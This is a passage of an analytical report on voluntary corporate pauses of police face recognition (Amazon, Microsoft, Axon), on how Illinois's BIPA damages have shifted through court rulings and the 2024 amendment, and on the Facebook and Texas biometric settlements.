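In 2024 the company barred police worldwide from using another product, its Azure OpenAI service, for real-time face recognition on body cameras and other mobile cameras. It also says it once turned down a California police department that wanted real-time face recognition on body cameras and dash cams (Biometric Update's *Microsoft further limits law enforcement use of its facial recognition*). Microsoft's earlier ban probably still leaves out federal agencies such as the DEA, because in 2023 its website described the ban as covering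 "state or local police", according to Wilding.

Axon kept face matching off police body cameras for six years. On December 2, 2025, it announced a trial with police in Edmonton, Canada. In *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras*, its chief executive, Rick Smith (2025), wrote that the technology had become much more accurate but stressed that the trial was "not a launch."

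About 50 officers took part in the body camera trial. The software looked for 6,341 people whom police had flagged for reasons such as violence or escape risk, and another 724 with serious criminal warrants, according to Daily Herald's *AI-powered police body cameras, once taboo, get tested*. Staff reviewed the matches later, and officers did not see them in the field. A fault stopped the matching for a week. Alberta's privacy regulator warned that it had not approved the trial, and police replied that they had to submit a privacy assessment but did not need approval. In April 2026 the chair of the city's police commission said he expected a report before any further action (Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*).

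Axon's refusal has therefore ended in Canada. It appears to continue in the United States, although Smith wrote that the company would apply what it learned to future evaluations there. He also wrote that Axon had continued laboratory research throughout the pause, which is hard to reconcile with its agreement not to develop face-matching products.

Axon also decided for itself when the technology was ready. Barry Friedman, a former chair of its ethics board, wants the company to disclose its evaluations. He and seven other board members resigned in 2022 over Axon's plans for a Taser-equipped drone.

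### Who else supplied the police

A company's pause reduces total police use by less if police move their searches to other suppliers. If the paused product accounts for a share *s* of all police searches, and police move a fraction *d* of those searches elsewhere, total use falls by *s* × (1 − *d*). For example, if Rekognition had handled 10% of police searches and police had moved three-quarters of them, the total would have fallen by 2.5%. Microsoft's share among US police departments was zero, so its pledge could only prevent future growth.

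Nobody outside Amazon seems to know Rekognition's share of the police market, but it was probably small. Honovich and others told NBC News that none of the three companies led the police surveillance market. Competitors already selling to police included Clearview AI and Briefcam, which had no consumer brand that protests could damage.

Clearview was already widespread before the pauses. By February 2020, staff at more than 1,800 public bodies had tried it, according to BuzzFeed News' *A Government Watchdog May Have Missed Clearview AI Use*. Larger biometric companies also had government customers. The Edmonton Police Service, which has a contract for NEC's face recognition software, says hundreds of law enforcement agencies worldwide use it. According to Biometric Update's *US federal agencies plan to increase facial recognition use, GAO report says*, Idemia supplied the matching software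 for a US military database of faces, fingerprints and other biometrics.

Police could still buy from these suppliers after the pauses, and Clearview has kept its government customers. In June 2026 Biometric Update reported that the State Department was moving to buy Clearview licences for police in Colombia. The next month it reported that a judge had ordered disclosure of Clearview's role in an arrest in Washington, DC.

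### What the search counts show

Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, said in March 2023 that US police had run nearly a million searches with its software, though police had not confirmed the figure (BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police*). By June 2024 he put the number of law enforcement searches at 2 million (Biometric Update's *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*). If both figures are running totals, the second million took only about 15 months. Some of the growth may have come from abroad, where Clearview was seeking new clients, and the company has an incentive to report high numbers. Still, the figures suggest that police did not lose interest in face recognition after 2020.

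Federal audits are more independent, though their counts are incomplete. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, examined seven law enforcement agencies in the Justice and Homeland Security departments. Six of them reported about 63,000 searches through commercial and nonprofit services between October 2019 and March 2022, or 69 a day. The true number was higher, because the FBI could not fully account for its searches on two services and Customs and Border Protection had no counts. GAO also warned that the seven agencies were not representative of law enforcement as a whole.

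GAO's total of 63,000 searches does not separate those made before the pauses from those made after. The names of the services are more informative. The agencies used Clearview, IntelCenter, Thorn and Marinus Analytics, and Amazon had named the last two in June 2020 as organizations that could keep using Rekognition. The FBI told GAO that it used a Marinus service in human trafficking investigations. If that service relied on Rekognition, as Amazon's exemption suggests, the FBI may have kept indirect access to Amazon's software. A count of Amazon's police customers would not include that access.

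By April 2023 the DEA, the Secret Service and the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives had stopped using the services that GAO reviewed, while the other four agencies had not. The company pauses probably did not cause the three agencies to stop, since IBM, Amazon and Microsoft did not run any of those services.

Some agencies did not know which products their staff used. In 2021 GAO found that 13 of 14 federal agencies whose officers used face recognition in criminal investigations lacked complete, up-to-date information on the systems they used. BuzzFeed News then identified five federal agencies that had not reported any Clearview use to GAO, although leaked data suggested that their staff had run searches with it.

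Even complete records would not isolate the effect of the pauses, because police in the summer of 2020 also faced mass protests, a pandemic and new city bans. A fair test needs a comparison group, such as similar agencies that had always used another product. Researchers could subtract the change in searches at those agencies from the change at agencies that lost Rekognition.

If searches rose by 10% among former Rekognition customers and by 30% in the comparison group, the pause may have slowed growth in use. If searches rose by 30% in both groups, the former customers probably found substitutes. To make this comparison, researchers would need a list of those customers, which POGO in 2020 urged the companies to publish, and search logs, which some agencies never kept.

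Without such a comparison, the growth in Clearview searches does not establish that Amazon's pause caused displacement, because searches might have grown just as fast without the pause. The comparison could still miss some benefits. If the pauses made all police departments more cautious, searches would fall in both groups, and subtracting one group's change from the other's would hide the effect.

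### Why organizations abandon algorithms

Research on abandoned algorithms helps explain how the pauses came about but does not measure their effect on police. In *The Fall of an Algorithm*, Johnson, Moharana and colleagues (2024) looked for cases where an organization had stopped using a harmful algorithm or critics had called on it to stop. They searched earlier research, the web and three databases of AI incidents, and consulted experts.

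They chose 40 cases from these, including 16 outside the United States. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms. The researchers built a timeline of each case from public sources and looked for recurring types of event, a method known as thematic analysis. They stopped adding cases when more cases produced no new themes.

Researchers found six phases in the abandonment of an algorithmic system, which can repeat or occur out of order. People discover a harm, gather evidence about it, publicize it and argue with the organization responsible. The organization then makes a decision, and in the last phase the system ends. In Arkansas, for instance, an algorithm cut the hours of home care that disabled people received. The state stopped using it three years later, after a campaign by those affected and a court ruling against it.

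Face recognition followed a similar course. Gender Shades and the ACLU's test supplied evidence, and campaigners publicized it for two years before the companies acted. Johnson and colleagues also found that abandonment depends on how visible the criticism is and whom the organization markets to. This may help explain why companies with household names paused while Clearview carried on.

The 24 abandoned algorithms do not show that campaigns succeed 60% of the time, because Johnson and colleagues deliberately chose a varied set of well-documented cases, and quiet failures probably left fewer records. They also suspect that organizations had motives that public sources did not reveal, such as shareholder pressure or financial forecasts. IBM's exit fits that suspicion, since it had only a small share of the market. The study's main limitation on the question of police use is that it covers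 organizations' decisions to stop, and when a vendor abandons a product, its customers can buy a similar one elsewhere.

### Did the pauses change norms?

Defenders can argue that the pauses changed what companies were willing to sell and what buyers had to accept, even where police kept running face searches. Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, told NBC News that the announcements showed the value of organizing and research, though she doubted that the companies had changed their minds about the technology.

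Body cameras are the best example of such a change. Axon dominates the US market, and its closest competitor, Motorola Solutions, also held back. Motorola says it could add face recognition to its cameras but has "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively, according to the Daily Herald. Motorola has not ruled out doing so later.

For six years, then, a US police department that wanted real-time face recognition on its body cameras could not get it from Axon and would have had trouble finding a substitute. In the earlier formula, *s* was potentially large and *d* was small. Axon's pause may not be the only reason police went without it, since three states had stopped police from using face recognition with body cameras and the software was less accurate on live video than on posed photographs.

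There is less evidence that norms changed in police purchasing. Amazon's contract conditions and Microsoft's approval process would have been unusual in 2018, when the ACLU could just pay to run its test of Rekognition. Both companies now ask customers to justify or disclose at least some of their uses. But these rules bind only the two companies' customers, and the agencies that GAO examined were slow to adopt similar ones.

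All seven agencies began using outside services without requiring face recognition training, and only two had introduced a requirement by April 2023. Of the 196 FBI staff who had used one of the services, only 10 had completed face recognition training. Three of the seven agencies had face recognition policies or guidance that addressed civil rights. These GAO findings, from three years after the pauses, suggest that the pauses did not set a standard for law enforcement generally.

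### Five tests for a voluntary pause

The face recognition pauses suggest five tests for judging any company's voluntary pause.

| Test | What to ask | Strongest example | Weakest example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Which customers and uses do the contract terms cover? | Microsoft: use by or for US police departments | IBM: "general purpose" products, undefined |
| End condition | What must happen before sales resume, and who decides? | Microsoft: a national law | Amazon since 2021: no stated condition |
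| Revenue at stake | What sales does the company give up? | Axon: a feature its police customers wanted | Microsoft: no sales to US police departments |
| Availability of substitutes | Can customers get the same thing elsewhere? | Axon: its closest competitor also held back | Amazon: many other vendors |
| Outside verification | Can anyone independent check compliance? | Axon: an outside ethics board, until most of its influence was gone | Amazon: no independent check on who uses face comparison |

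A company can do well on some tests and still have almost no effect. Microsoft's pledge had a clear scope and a demanding end condition, but it withdrew nothing that US police departments were using. A pause that costs a company no revenue is easy to keep but changes little. Giving up revenue can make a pause matter a great deal, but it also gives the company a reason to end it. Axon's customers kept asking for face recognition, and after six years the company began testing it.

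Scope needs checking more than once, because a company can narrow a pause after announcing it, as Amazon did within weeks.

Verification of the pauses was poor. Axon's ethics board could advise the company and publish its views, but it could not stop the Edmonton trial. Amazon's pause had even less outside scrutiny. Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee, alleged in a UK employment case that British police had used Rekognition on millions of mugshots in a national database. Amazon denies breaching its pause, and Biometric Update had not verified the documents Forrest supplied when it published *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition*. An independent auditor with access to Amazon's customer records could have checked the claim.

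## How the Illinois biometric privacy law puts a price on violations

A company can narrow or drop a voluntary pause without owing money, but a company that violates BIPA can owe $1,000 or $5,000 to every person whose fingerprint or face it scanned. Since 2019, the courts and the Illinois legislature have repeatedly changed how to calculate the total, and one restaurant chain's potential liability has ranged from under $10 million to more than $17 billion.

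### Five duties

Illinois legislators worried in 2008 that a person whose biometric data leaks "has no recourse", because nobody can be issued a new fingerprint, as Harger (2023) recounts in *Who Benefits from BIPA?* The act puts five duties on private companies and other private bodies:

1. **Retention policy.** A company must publish a written schedule for keeping biometric data and destroying it permanently. It must destroy the data once it has served its purpose, or within three years of its last contact with the person, whichever comes first.
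2. **Notice and consent.** Before collecting the data, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a signed release. An employer may make signing a condition of the job.
3. **No sale.** A company may not sell, lease, trade or otherwise profit from the data.
4. **Limits on disclosure.** A company may not pass the data on without consent, except to complete a financial transaction the person asked for or to comply with a law, warrant or subpoena.
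5. **Security.** A company must protect the data with the care that is reasonable in its industry, and at least as well as it protects its other sensitive information.

Courts have struggled most with the ban on profiting. Microsoft and Amazon both obtained Diversity in Faces, a collection of face images, from IBM, and people in the pictures sued. A court dismissed the profit claim against Microsoft because the plaintiffs had not shown that its products gave anyone access to their data. But the claim against Amazon survived, on the theory that the data had become part of the product Amazon was selling. Yew and Xiang (2022), in *Regulating Facial Processing Technologies*, suspect that both companies had used the images in much the same way, to train software, which would make the two outcomes hard to reconcile.

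Several of the duties apply only to a company that possesses the data, which makes it harder to sue over software that runs on the customer's own phone. In August 2026 the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Illinois, ruled for Samsung because phone and tablet users had not plausibly alleged that the company possessed their data (Law360's *7th Circ. Upholds Samsung Win In Biometric Privacy Suit*). But in June a federal judge let a class action against Apple over face scans in its Photos app go ahead (Bilyk, 2026, *Apple can’t shake huge class action over Photos face scans*).

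### Who is exempt

BIPA does not cover state and local government agencies, so it does not require an Illinois police force to give notice or get consent before running face searches. The act also exempts a contractor of such an agency "when working for" it. Companies and plaintiffs have disputed the meaning of that phrase because many large businesses hold some government contract.

Truck drivers sued Union Pacific for scanning their fingerprints. The railroad had contracts with Chicago's commuter rail agency and argued that it was exempt for as long as the contracts lasted. The Seventh Circuit rejected that argument on September 30, 2026, in *Payton v. Union Pacific*. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the exemption's wording could mean either "during the time" or "in the course of" government work, and that Illinois appellate judges had unanimously chosen the second meaning (Bilyk (2026),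 in *Truck drivers’ class action against Union Pacific proceeds*). A face recognition vendor therefore seems to be exempt when it runs searches for the Chicago police, but not when it sells the same searches to a shop.

The law also exempts financial institutions covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which has its own privacy rules, and this exemption can apply to companies that are not banks. When a woman sued Nuance Communications for making a voiceprint of her during a call to a financial advisor, a trial judge held that Nuance was a financial institution because federal rules list checking customers' identities as a financial activity. She appealed, and the Seventh Circuit heard the case in October 2025, according to Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm that defends companies against such claims.

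The act also exempts data that a company captures from a patient in a health care setting. Eyewear and skincare companies have tried to use this exemption for online tools that scan customers' faces. A New Jersey federal judge refused to treat the users of an AI skincare tool as patients. In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit revived a suit over virtual glasses, saying the trial judge needed more evidence before deciding whether the exemption applied (Law360's *7th Circ. Revives BIPA Suit Over Virtual Try-On Tool*).

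### How much a violation costs

A person who wins a BIPA case may recover $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one, or their actual losses if those are greater. A judge can also order the company to pay the winner's legal fees and change its practices. Few lawyers would take a $1,000 case without the prospect of those fees. Most of the money comes from class actions, in which one person sues on behalf of everyone in the same position.

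A company that looks only at the money would compare its expected payment with the profit from breaking the law:

*expected payment = N × k × D × p*

Here *N* is the number of people affected, *k* is how many times each person can recover damages, *D* is the amount per recovery, and *p* is the chance that the company has to pay. The law deters the company if the result exceeds *G*, the profit from the practice. If the company could get consent and continue the practice, *G* is only what it saves by not asking. If it could never get consent, *G* may be the profit of the whole business.

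#### Rosenbach raised the chance of paying

After *Rosenbach*, companies in Illinois courts could no longer defend themselves by arguing that a plaintiff had lost nothing, so *p* rose sharply for any company that had never asked for consent.

Lawyers noticed, and BIPA cases in federal court rose from 12 in 2018 to 173 in 2020, according to *The Who, Why, and Where of Biometric Privacy Litigation* (Fensom, Lehmann and colleagues, 2025). Harger, who combined state and federal filings, counted 9 in 2018, 134 in 2019 and 209 in 2020. Her 2018 count is lower than the federal count alone, so at least one of the databases is missing cases, but missing cases can't explain such a large increase. Some of the increase may reflect the spread of fingerprint scanners.

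Federal courts still require a concrete injury under the US Constitution. Yew and Xiang report that judges in cases against Apple and IBM treated consent as a duty owed to the individual and let those claims stand. The judges treated the retention policy as a duty owed to the public, and found that the plaintiffs had not alleged enough harm to themselves. A company that defeats a claim this way may still face it in an Illinois court.

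#### Tims raised the number of people

In *Tims v. Black Horse Carriers*, decided in February 2023, the Illinois Supreme Court gave people five years to bring any BIPA claim. A lower court had allowed only one year for claims about disclosure and profit.

The longer period raises *N* most for employers with high staff turnover. Suppose a warehouse has 100 workers and replaces half of them every year. About 150 people will have used its time clock in the past year, but about 350 in the past five years, and all of them may have a claim.

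#### Cothron multiplied the recoveries

Two weeks later, the same court decided *Cothron v. White Castle*. Latrina Cothron, who managed a White Castle restaurant, had to scan her finger to see her pay stubs and use the company's computers. The court held that each scan created a new claim, which raised *k* from one to the number of scans.

White Castle told the court that damages could exceed $17 billion if Cothron sued on behalf of about 9,500 current and former workers. That is about $1.8 million per worker, or roughly 1,800 scans each at $1,000 a scan. At $5,000 a scan, it is roughly 360 scans each, which a worker who scanned once each workday would reach in about a year and a half.

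| Way of counting | $1,000 each | $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|
| One recovery per worker (9,500 workers) | $9.5 million | $47.5 million |
| One recovery per scan | More than $17 billion by White Castle's estimate, which implies about 1,800 scans per worker | More than $17 billion by White Castle's estimate, which implies about 360 scans per worker |

A one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the full $17 billion has an expected cost of $17 million, which is more than White Castle would pay if it were certain to lose and owed each worker $1,000.

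The court knew its ruling could lead to what White Castle called "annihilative liability", and invited the legislature to clarify the law on damages (DLA Piper's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA's 2024 Damages Amendment Applies Retroactively*). It also gave companies some protection by finding nothing in the act to authorize an award that would destroy a business. Judges appear to have discretion over the amount, because the act says that a winner "may" recover damages. *Cothron* therefore raised *k* but made *D* a maximum.

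The first BIPA case to reach a jury verdict shows how much money can depend on that discretion. In 2022 a federal jury found that the railroad BNSF had violated the act 45,600 times, once for each driver who had to register a fingerprint. At $5,000 per violation, the award came to $228 million. After *Cothron*, the judge threw out the award so that a new trial could set damages, and BNSF settled for $75 million. That is about $1,650 per driver before legal fees, or a third of the original award.

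#### The 2024 amendment and Clay brought the price down

Illinois amended BIPA in August 2024. A company that repeatedly collects the same biometric data from the same person by the same method now commits one violation, for which the person can recover at most once. A similar limit covers repeated disclosures to the same recipient.

Lawyers at Benesch read the cap as allowing each person one recovery for each type of violation (*BIPA Game Changer*, 2026). On that reading, a worker could recover twice if an employer collected their fingerprint and passed it to a vendor, both without consent. White Castle's range would double to between $19 million and $95 million, still less than 1% of $17 billion.

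The amendment did not say whether it applied to cases already filed. Most trial judges thought it did not. Elaine Bucklo, a federal judge, ruled that it did, then reversed herself four months later. Reginald Clay, who was suing Union Pacific, had scanned his finger about 1,500 times, so he alone could have sought up to $7.5 million under the old per-scan count (Mondaq's *BIPA Amendment Precluding Per Scan Recovery Held Retroactive*). At the argument in his case in February 2026, a judge said that "billions of dollars of consequences turn on how we label the change", according to Law360's *Reginald Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

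By "label" the judge meant the test that Illinois courts use when a statute is silent about old cases. A change to people's substantive rights or duties applies only to the future, but a change to remedies counts as procedural and applies to pending cases too. On April 1, 2026 the Seventh Circuit decided that this was a change to remedies. Wernick, in *7th Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Remedy Applies Retroactively*, and several law firms have since analyzed the ruling. The court gave two main reasons, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026):

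- The legislature had rewritten the section on damages and left the section on companies' duties alone.
- The new text limits what a person can recover, and does not change what a company may do.

The court added that plaintiffs had never been guaranteed a particular sum, because judges could already choose to award nothing. The most Clay could recover for those 1,500 scans fell to $5,000.

The Seventh Circuit was predicting how the Illinois Supreme Court would rule, and state judges don't have to follow its decision. Some observers had expected it to refer the question to the state court, but the panel thought the state's earlier rulings on retroactivity were clear enough (Beecher Local's *IL biometrics privacy reforms apply to past cases, too* (2026)). Illinois appellate courts had not addressed the issue by May 2026, according to Thompson Coburn's *Seventh Circuit Holds BIPA Damages Amendment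 Applies Retroactively* (2026), and the Illinois Supreme Court does not appear to have ruled on it since. A plaintiff with an old case in state court can therefore still ask for damages per scan, though the number of such cases shrinks as they settle.

| Decision | Term | Change |
|---|---|---|
| *Rosenbach* (2019) | Chance of paying, *p* | Up: no need to prove an injury |
| *Tims* (February 2023) | People affected, *N* | Up: five years of claims |
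| *Cothron* (February 2023) | Recoveries per person, *k*; damages, *D* | *k* up: one per scan. *D* possibly down: judges may award less |
| Amendment (August 2024) | *k* | Down: one per person, perhaps for each type of violation |
| *Clay* (April 2026) | *k* | Down in older federal cases as well |
| *Payton* (September 2026) | *p* | Up for companies with unrelated government contracts |

Violating the law now costs much more than it did in 2018 and much less than in 2023. Law360's *Biggest Illinois Decisions Of 2026* (2026) reports that experts expect *Clay* to reduce settlements. But the cases still have value. Squire Patton Boggs reports that plaintiffs filed at least 100 proposed class actions in 2025, when the cap already applied to new violations.

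### Who gets sued

Most BIPA defendants are ordinary employers. Fensom and colleagues at the consulting firm Analysis Group reviewed 909 cases filed in federal court between January 2015 and September 2024. Workers brought 58% of them and consumers 42%. Fingerprints were at issue in 52% of the cases and face geometry in 40%, and some cases involved more than one kind of data.

The workers and consumers mostly complained about different technologies. Fingerprints featured in 83% of the workers' cases, typically because staff had to clock in with a finger, while 84% of the consumers' cases involved face geometry. These percentages imply that consumers brought roughly 320 of the 360 or so face cases. Manufacturing and retail together accounted for 44% of all cases, but the manufacturers included many companies that make biometric equipment.

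Harger found a much higher share, with 88% of filings concerning employee time clocks. Her employer, Chamber of Progress, is a trade group funded by technology companies, and her report warns other states against copying BIPA. But the gap is partly due to her including state courts, where most time-clock cases stay because the workers and the employer are usually all in Illinois.

But 88% is probably too high. Harger calculated it before removing duplicates, such as cases that moved from state to federal court. After removing them, she still had 121 consumer cases. Her search found 677 filings, so if the consumer cases came from that list, at most 82% of the filings can be about time clocks. Her conclusion that most BIPA cases are about time clocks still seems right, at least for the years up to 2022.

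The company that made the scanner may face claims as well as the employer. Kronos, which sells time clocks, settled with workers for $15.3 million in 2022. But Fensom and colleagues cite a ruling that BIPA did not apply to Microsoft where it had "merely" provided technology to another company, which then collected the data. The law therefore applies most easily to developers that handle the data themselves.

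Harger mainly objects to how the settlement money is divided. In eight consumer settlements, law firms received an average of $11.5 million per case, while people who filed a claim got an average of $506. The funds totaled just over $900 million, including $650 million from Facebook. An average of $506 is disappointing as compensation, especially since the typical share of people who file a claim is 9%, according to court documents. But the split has little effect on deterrence, because a company that pays $10 million loses the same amount however the lawyers and their clients divide it.

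### What counts as "face geometry"?

BIPA covers a "scan of hand or face geometry" but does not define the phrase. Yew and Xiang, then at MIT and Sony AI respectively, explain that lawsuits have applied it to two quite different kinds of data.

A faceprint can include skin tone and texture as well as the shape of the face. The law's term "geometry" therefore doesn't quite describe it, but courts have accepted that the law applies to faceprints. Facebook used them to suggest whom to tag in a photograph.

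The other is a set of facial landmarks, points that mark features such as the eyes, nose and lips. Programs may use anywhere from five to more than 90. Software that lets a customer try on glasses through a webcam needs landmarks to position the glasses, but doesn't need to identify the customer.

Plaintiffs can point out that the act lists face geometry as a biometric identifier without requiring that anyone use the scan to identify someone. Companies reply that data that can't identify a person is not an "identifier". In *Zellmer v. Meta* (2024), the federal appeals court for the western states held that the act did not cover the numbers Facebook had computed from the faces of people without accounts, because those numbers could not identify anyone.

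A second dispute arises because the act excludes photographs. Google and the photo-printing company Shutterfly argued that the exclusion also covered measurements taken from photographs. Judges rejected the argument in 2017. If they had accepted it, BIPA would have covered hardly any of the face identification software that worries civil liberties groups, since most of it analyzes photographs.

These definitions affect many cases. Virtual try-on tools accounted for 19% of Harger's consumer cases, and face recognition databases for 17%. A broad definition makes companies pay for software that doesn't track anyone, but people are left unprotected under a narrow one when a company uses facial landmarks to guess their emotions, which Yew and Xiang note can be done without identifying them. Companies usually settle before a court decides such questions, so developers still have limited guidance.

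### Ruinous liability or cheap consent?

Business groups had a strong case against the damages that *Cothron* allowed. A restaurant chain could owe $17 billion for a practice that had cost nobody any money, and the total kept growing until somebody sued. Justice David Overstreet wrote in his dissent, which Harger quotes, that the legislature had not meant to impose "punitive, crippling liability" for repeated scans of the same finger. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) and its allies asked the Seventh Circuit to limit damages in the *Clay* appeals.

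The argument that the law's damages are excessive is much weaker now that each person can recover only once. A company with 100 affected workers faces at most $100,000 for negligent collection, plus legal fees. That could hurt a small firm, but judges may award less. The widely quoted $17 billion was White Castle's own estimate of its exposure. The company had a strong incentive to make the figure sound alarming, and no court ordered it to pay that amount.

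Employers can also avoid the liability cheaply. They already have new staff sign forms, and one more would cover the notice and the release. The 2024 amendment confirmed that an electronic signature is enough. For time clocks, *G* is therefore close to the cost of a form, and even a modest expected payment should persuade an employer who knows about the law to comply. A small firm that did not know about it could have broken it for years without warning, because BIPA produced little litigation until 2015.

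New York City's 2021 biometric ordinance is gentler. It lets customers sue shops for $500 over a missing notice, but only if the shop fails to post one within 30 days of a complaint. This grace period spares businesses that made an honest mistake, but it also lets a business ignore the law until somebody complains, since it pays nothing if it then posts the notice in time.

A signed consent form does not always keep a company out of court. In June 2026, a federal judge let a former employee of the trucking company Universal Intermodal sue on behalf of a class, even though some class members might have signed consent forms (Law360's *Universal Trucker Gets Class OK In Ill. Biometric Privacy Row*). The company may still defeat those members' claims, but it has to pay lawyers to do so.

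The ease of getting consent also limits what BIPA can achieve at work. Fensom and colleagues point out that workers may have little chance to opt out of scanning. If an employer can make signing a consent form a condition of the job, it can comply with the law and scan just as many fingers as before.

Consent to face identification in public, by contrast, can be very expensive or impossible to get. A shop cannot collect a signature from everyone who walks past its camera, and Clearview could not have asked the people in billions of online photographs. BIPA is closer to a ban for businesses like these. Their *G* is the profit from the whole practice, so a price more than high enough to make an employer hand out a consent form may be too low to make them stop.

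## Did biometric lawsuits change what companies deployed?

Biometric lawsuits changed some products, but the largest payments led to few changes because the companies had usually dropped the disputed practice before they paid. Several companies withhold face-scanning features in Illinois and Texas while selling them elsewhere, which is the clearest sign that the lawsuits had an effect. Court orders also had an effect, especially on Clearview, which can no longer sell face searches to most private customers.

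### Facebook pays $650 million

In 2011 Facebook (now Meta) introduced Tag Suggestions, which compared faces in uploaded photos with stored faceprints and suggested names for the people shown. Illinois users sued in 2015, arguing that Facebook had made their faceprints without the notice and consent that BIPA requires.

Facebook argued that its user agreement put the dispute under California law and that the users had suffered no real injury. It lost on both points, according to the Northern District of California's *In re Facebook Biometric Information Privacy Litigation* (2021). The two sides then agreed to settle for $550 million, but Judge James Donato refused to approve the deal. He objected to the large discount on BIPA's statutory damages and to terms on Facebook's conduct that did not seem to require meaningful changes.

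Facebook added $100 million and clarified what it would change:

- It would switch face recognition off for every user who had not actively chosen it.
- It would delete the faceprints of people in the class unless they agreed to keep them after reading a separate explanation.
- It would delete the faceprints of class members who had not used Facebook for three years.

A Facebook product manager testified that the first change would apply worldwide. Donato approved the new settlement in February 2021.

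Nobody knew exactly how many people were in the class. Facebook's data supported an estimate of 6.9 million, while the list of people to notify had about 9.4 million names.

| | 6.9 million members | 9.4 million members |
|---|---|---|
| Settlement per member | $94 | $69 |
| Share of the $1,000 for a negligent violation | 9.4% | 6.9% |
| Total at $1,000 each | $6.9 billion | $9.4 billion |
| Total at $5,000 each, for reckless or intentional violations | $34.5 billion | $47 billion |

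The 1.57 million people who filed claims could expect at least $345 each, because class members who did not file got nothing. But Facebook's cost per person scanned was less than a tenth of the minimum damages in the act. Donato thought the discount reasonable because the users could have lost at trial. A jury might have decided that the relevant conduct took place on servers outside Illinois, or that Facebook's software did not scan "face geometry". He also noted that an award of many billions might be so disproportionate to the harm that it violated Facebook's right to due process.

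The lawsuit probably isn't the only reason Facebook switched to opt-in consent. In July 2019 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, fined Facebook $5 billion over its handling of personal data and restricted its use of face recognition. Facebook began moving users to an opt-in setting that September, several months before it reached the first settlement.

Opt-in consent did not end the scanning either. *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* (Pesenti, 2021) reports that by November 2021 more than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in and the company held more than a billion faceprints.

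### Why did Facebook shut the system down?

Jerome Pesenti, then Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, announced that the company would close Facebook's facial recognition system and delete all of its faceprints. He attributed the decision to "growing societal concerns" about the technology and regulators' failure to provide clear rules, and did not mention the lawsuits.

Pesenti acknowledged that Facebook's automatic image descriptions would no longer tell blind users which of their friends appeared in a photo. Meta kept the option of using face verification to help people get into locked accounts, confirm their identity for financial products or unlock a device. Pesenti also wrote that the company would keep exploring facial recognition that runs on a person's own device.

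EFF takes a less generous view, writing in 2026 that Meta stopped only after it "faced the legal and financial consequences". The shutdown came eight months after Donato approved the settlement, which fits that account. Facebook also still faced a BIPA suit by Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account but appeared in other people's photos. An opt-in setting could not solve that problem, since Facebook had to analyze a face before it could tell whether the person was a user. In 2021, Meta could not have counted on winning the case. A judge later found that Zellmer had no standing to sue over Facebook's data retention policies, as Biometric Update reported, and an appeals court ruled for the company in 2024.

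Other causes fit the timing equally well. *Facebook Doesn't See Your Face*, a news item from the time, mentions the FTC's restrictions and the "firestorm" over documents that a former employee had just leaked. It also describes the decision as part of a trend that began with IBM, Amazon and Microsoft. EPIC director Alan Butler said his group had identified the problem more than 10 years earlier, and that its slow resolution showed the need for clearer rules and an active regulator.

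The scale of the shutdown also suggests that BIPA was not the only reason for it. The Illinois class had 6.9 million members by Facebook's estimate, less than 1% of the people whose faceprints Meta deleted. If the company had worried only about BIPA, it could have switched the system off in Illinois alone. The lawsuit probably contributed to the decision by making the feature more expensive to keep, but there is no good way to separate its influence from that of the FTC, the leaks and public opinion.

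### Texas collects $1.4 billion

Texas passed its own biometric privacy law in 2009. Like BIPA, it requires notice and consent, but only the attorney general can enforce it. According to the law firm Hunton, the first suit under the law came in 2022, when Attorney General Ken Paxton sued Meta over Tag Suggestions. He accused the company of running face recognition for more than a decade on "virtually every face" in photos uploaded to Facebook. Paxton sued three months after Meta announced the shutdown, so the suit cannot have caused it, although fear of a suit might have.

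Meta settled with Texas in July 2024 for $1.4 billion, payable over five years. Biometric Update's *Meta's $1.4B settlement in Texas biometric data privacy lawsuit approved* reports that Meta maintained it had complied with the law. Texas could seek up to $25,000 per violation, so the settlement equals the maximum penalty for 56,000 violations, though the state had accused Meta of capturing the data of millions of Texans.

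Texas received roughly $45 per resident in its settlement, and the Illinois users won roughly $51 per resident of their state. Relative to population, a public official can therefore recover about as much money as a class action, though officials may be slower to try. Consumer Reports, a consumer advocacy group, praised Paxton but said that states bring too few privacy cases, according to The Texas Tribune (2024).

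Public enforcement also involved large legal fees. *Meta's $1.4 billion settlement with Texas includes biometric safe harbor* (Swift, 2024) reports that the outside lawyers Texas hired could receive up to $225 million from the first payment, and that the state set aside another $3 million a year for fees. Together, the fees could reach 17% of the settlement. The lawyers in the Illinois case asked for nearly the same share, but Judge Donato awarded them less.

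Meta stopped using Tag Suggestions in 2021, before the deal that Paxton said would "stop the company's practice" of capturing Texans' biometric data without authorization. The court's judgment forbids Meta to violate the state's biometric law, according to Vinson & Elkins' *Texas Biometrics Case Highlights Need for Consent*. Meta already had to obey that law, but violating a court order carries additional risks.

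The most unusual term lets Meta tell the Texas attorney general about a planned use of biometric data and gives the state 30 days to respond. If Texas objects, the two sides have 60 days to resolve the dispute. If Texas approves the plan or does not object, it generally cannot sue over that conduct later, unless Meta misled the state or circumstances change materially.

The Texas Tribune says Meta must give this notice, but the wording Swift quotes covers conduct "for which Meta seeks to confer with the State", which seems to leave the choice to Meta. The process could give regulators an early look at a risky product, but it could also give Meta lasting protection if an understaffed office misses a deadline.

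Meta could easily afford the $1.4 billion settlement, which equaled a little over three days of its revenue that quarter ($39.1 billion). In May 2025 Google agreed to pay Texas $1.375 billion over claims about location tracking, private browsing and biometric data. Google said the settlement required no new product changes.

### Meta returns to face recognition

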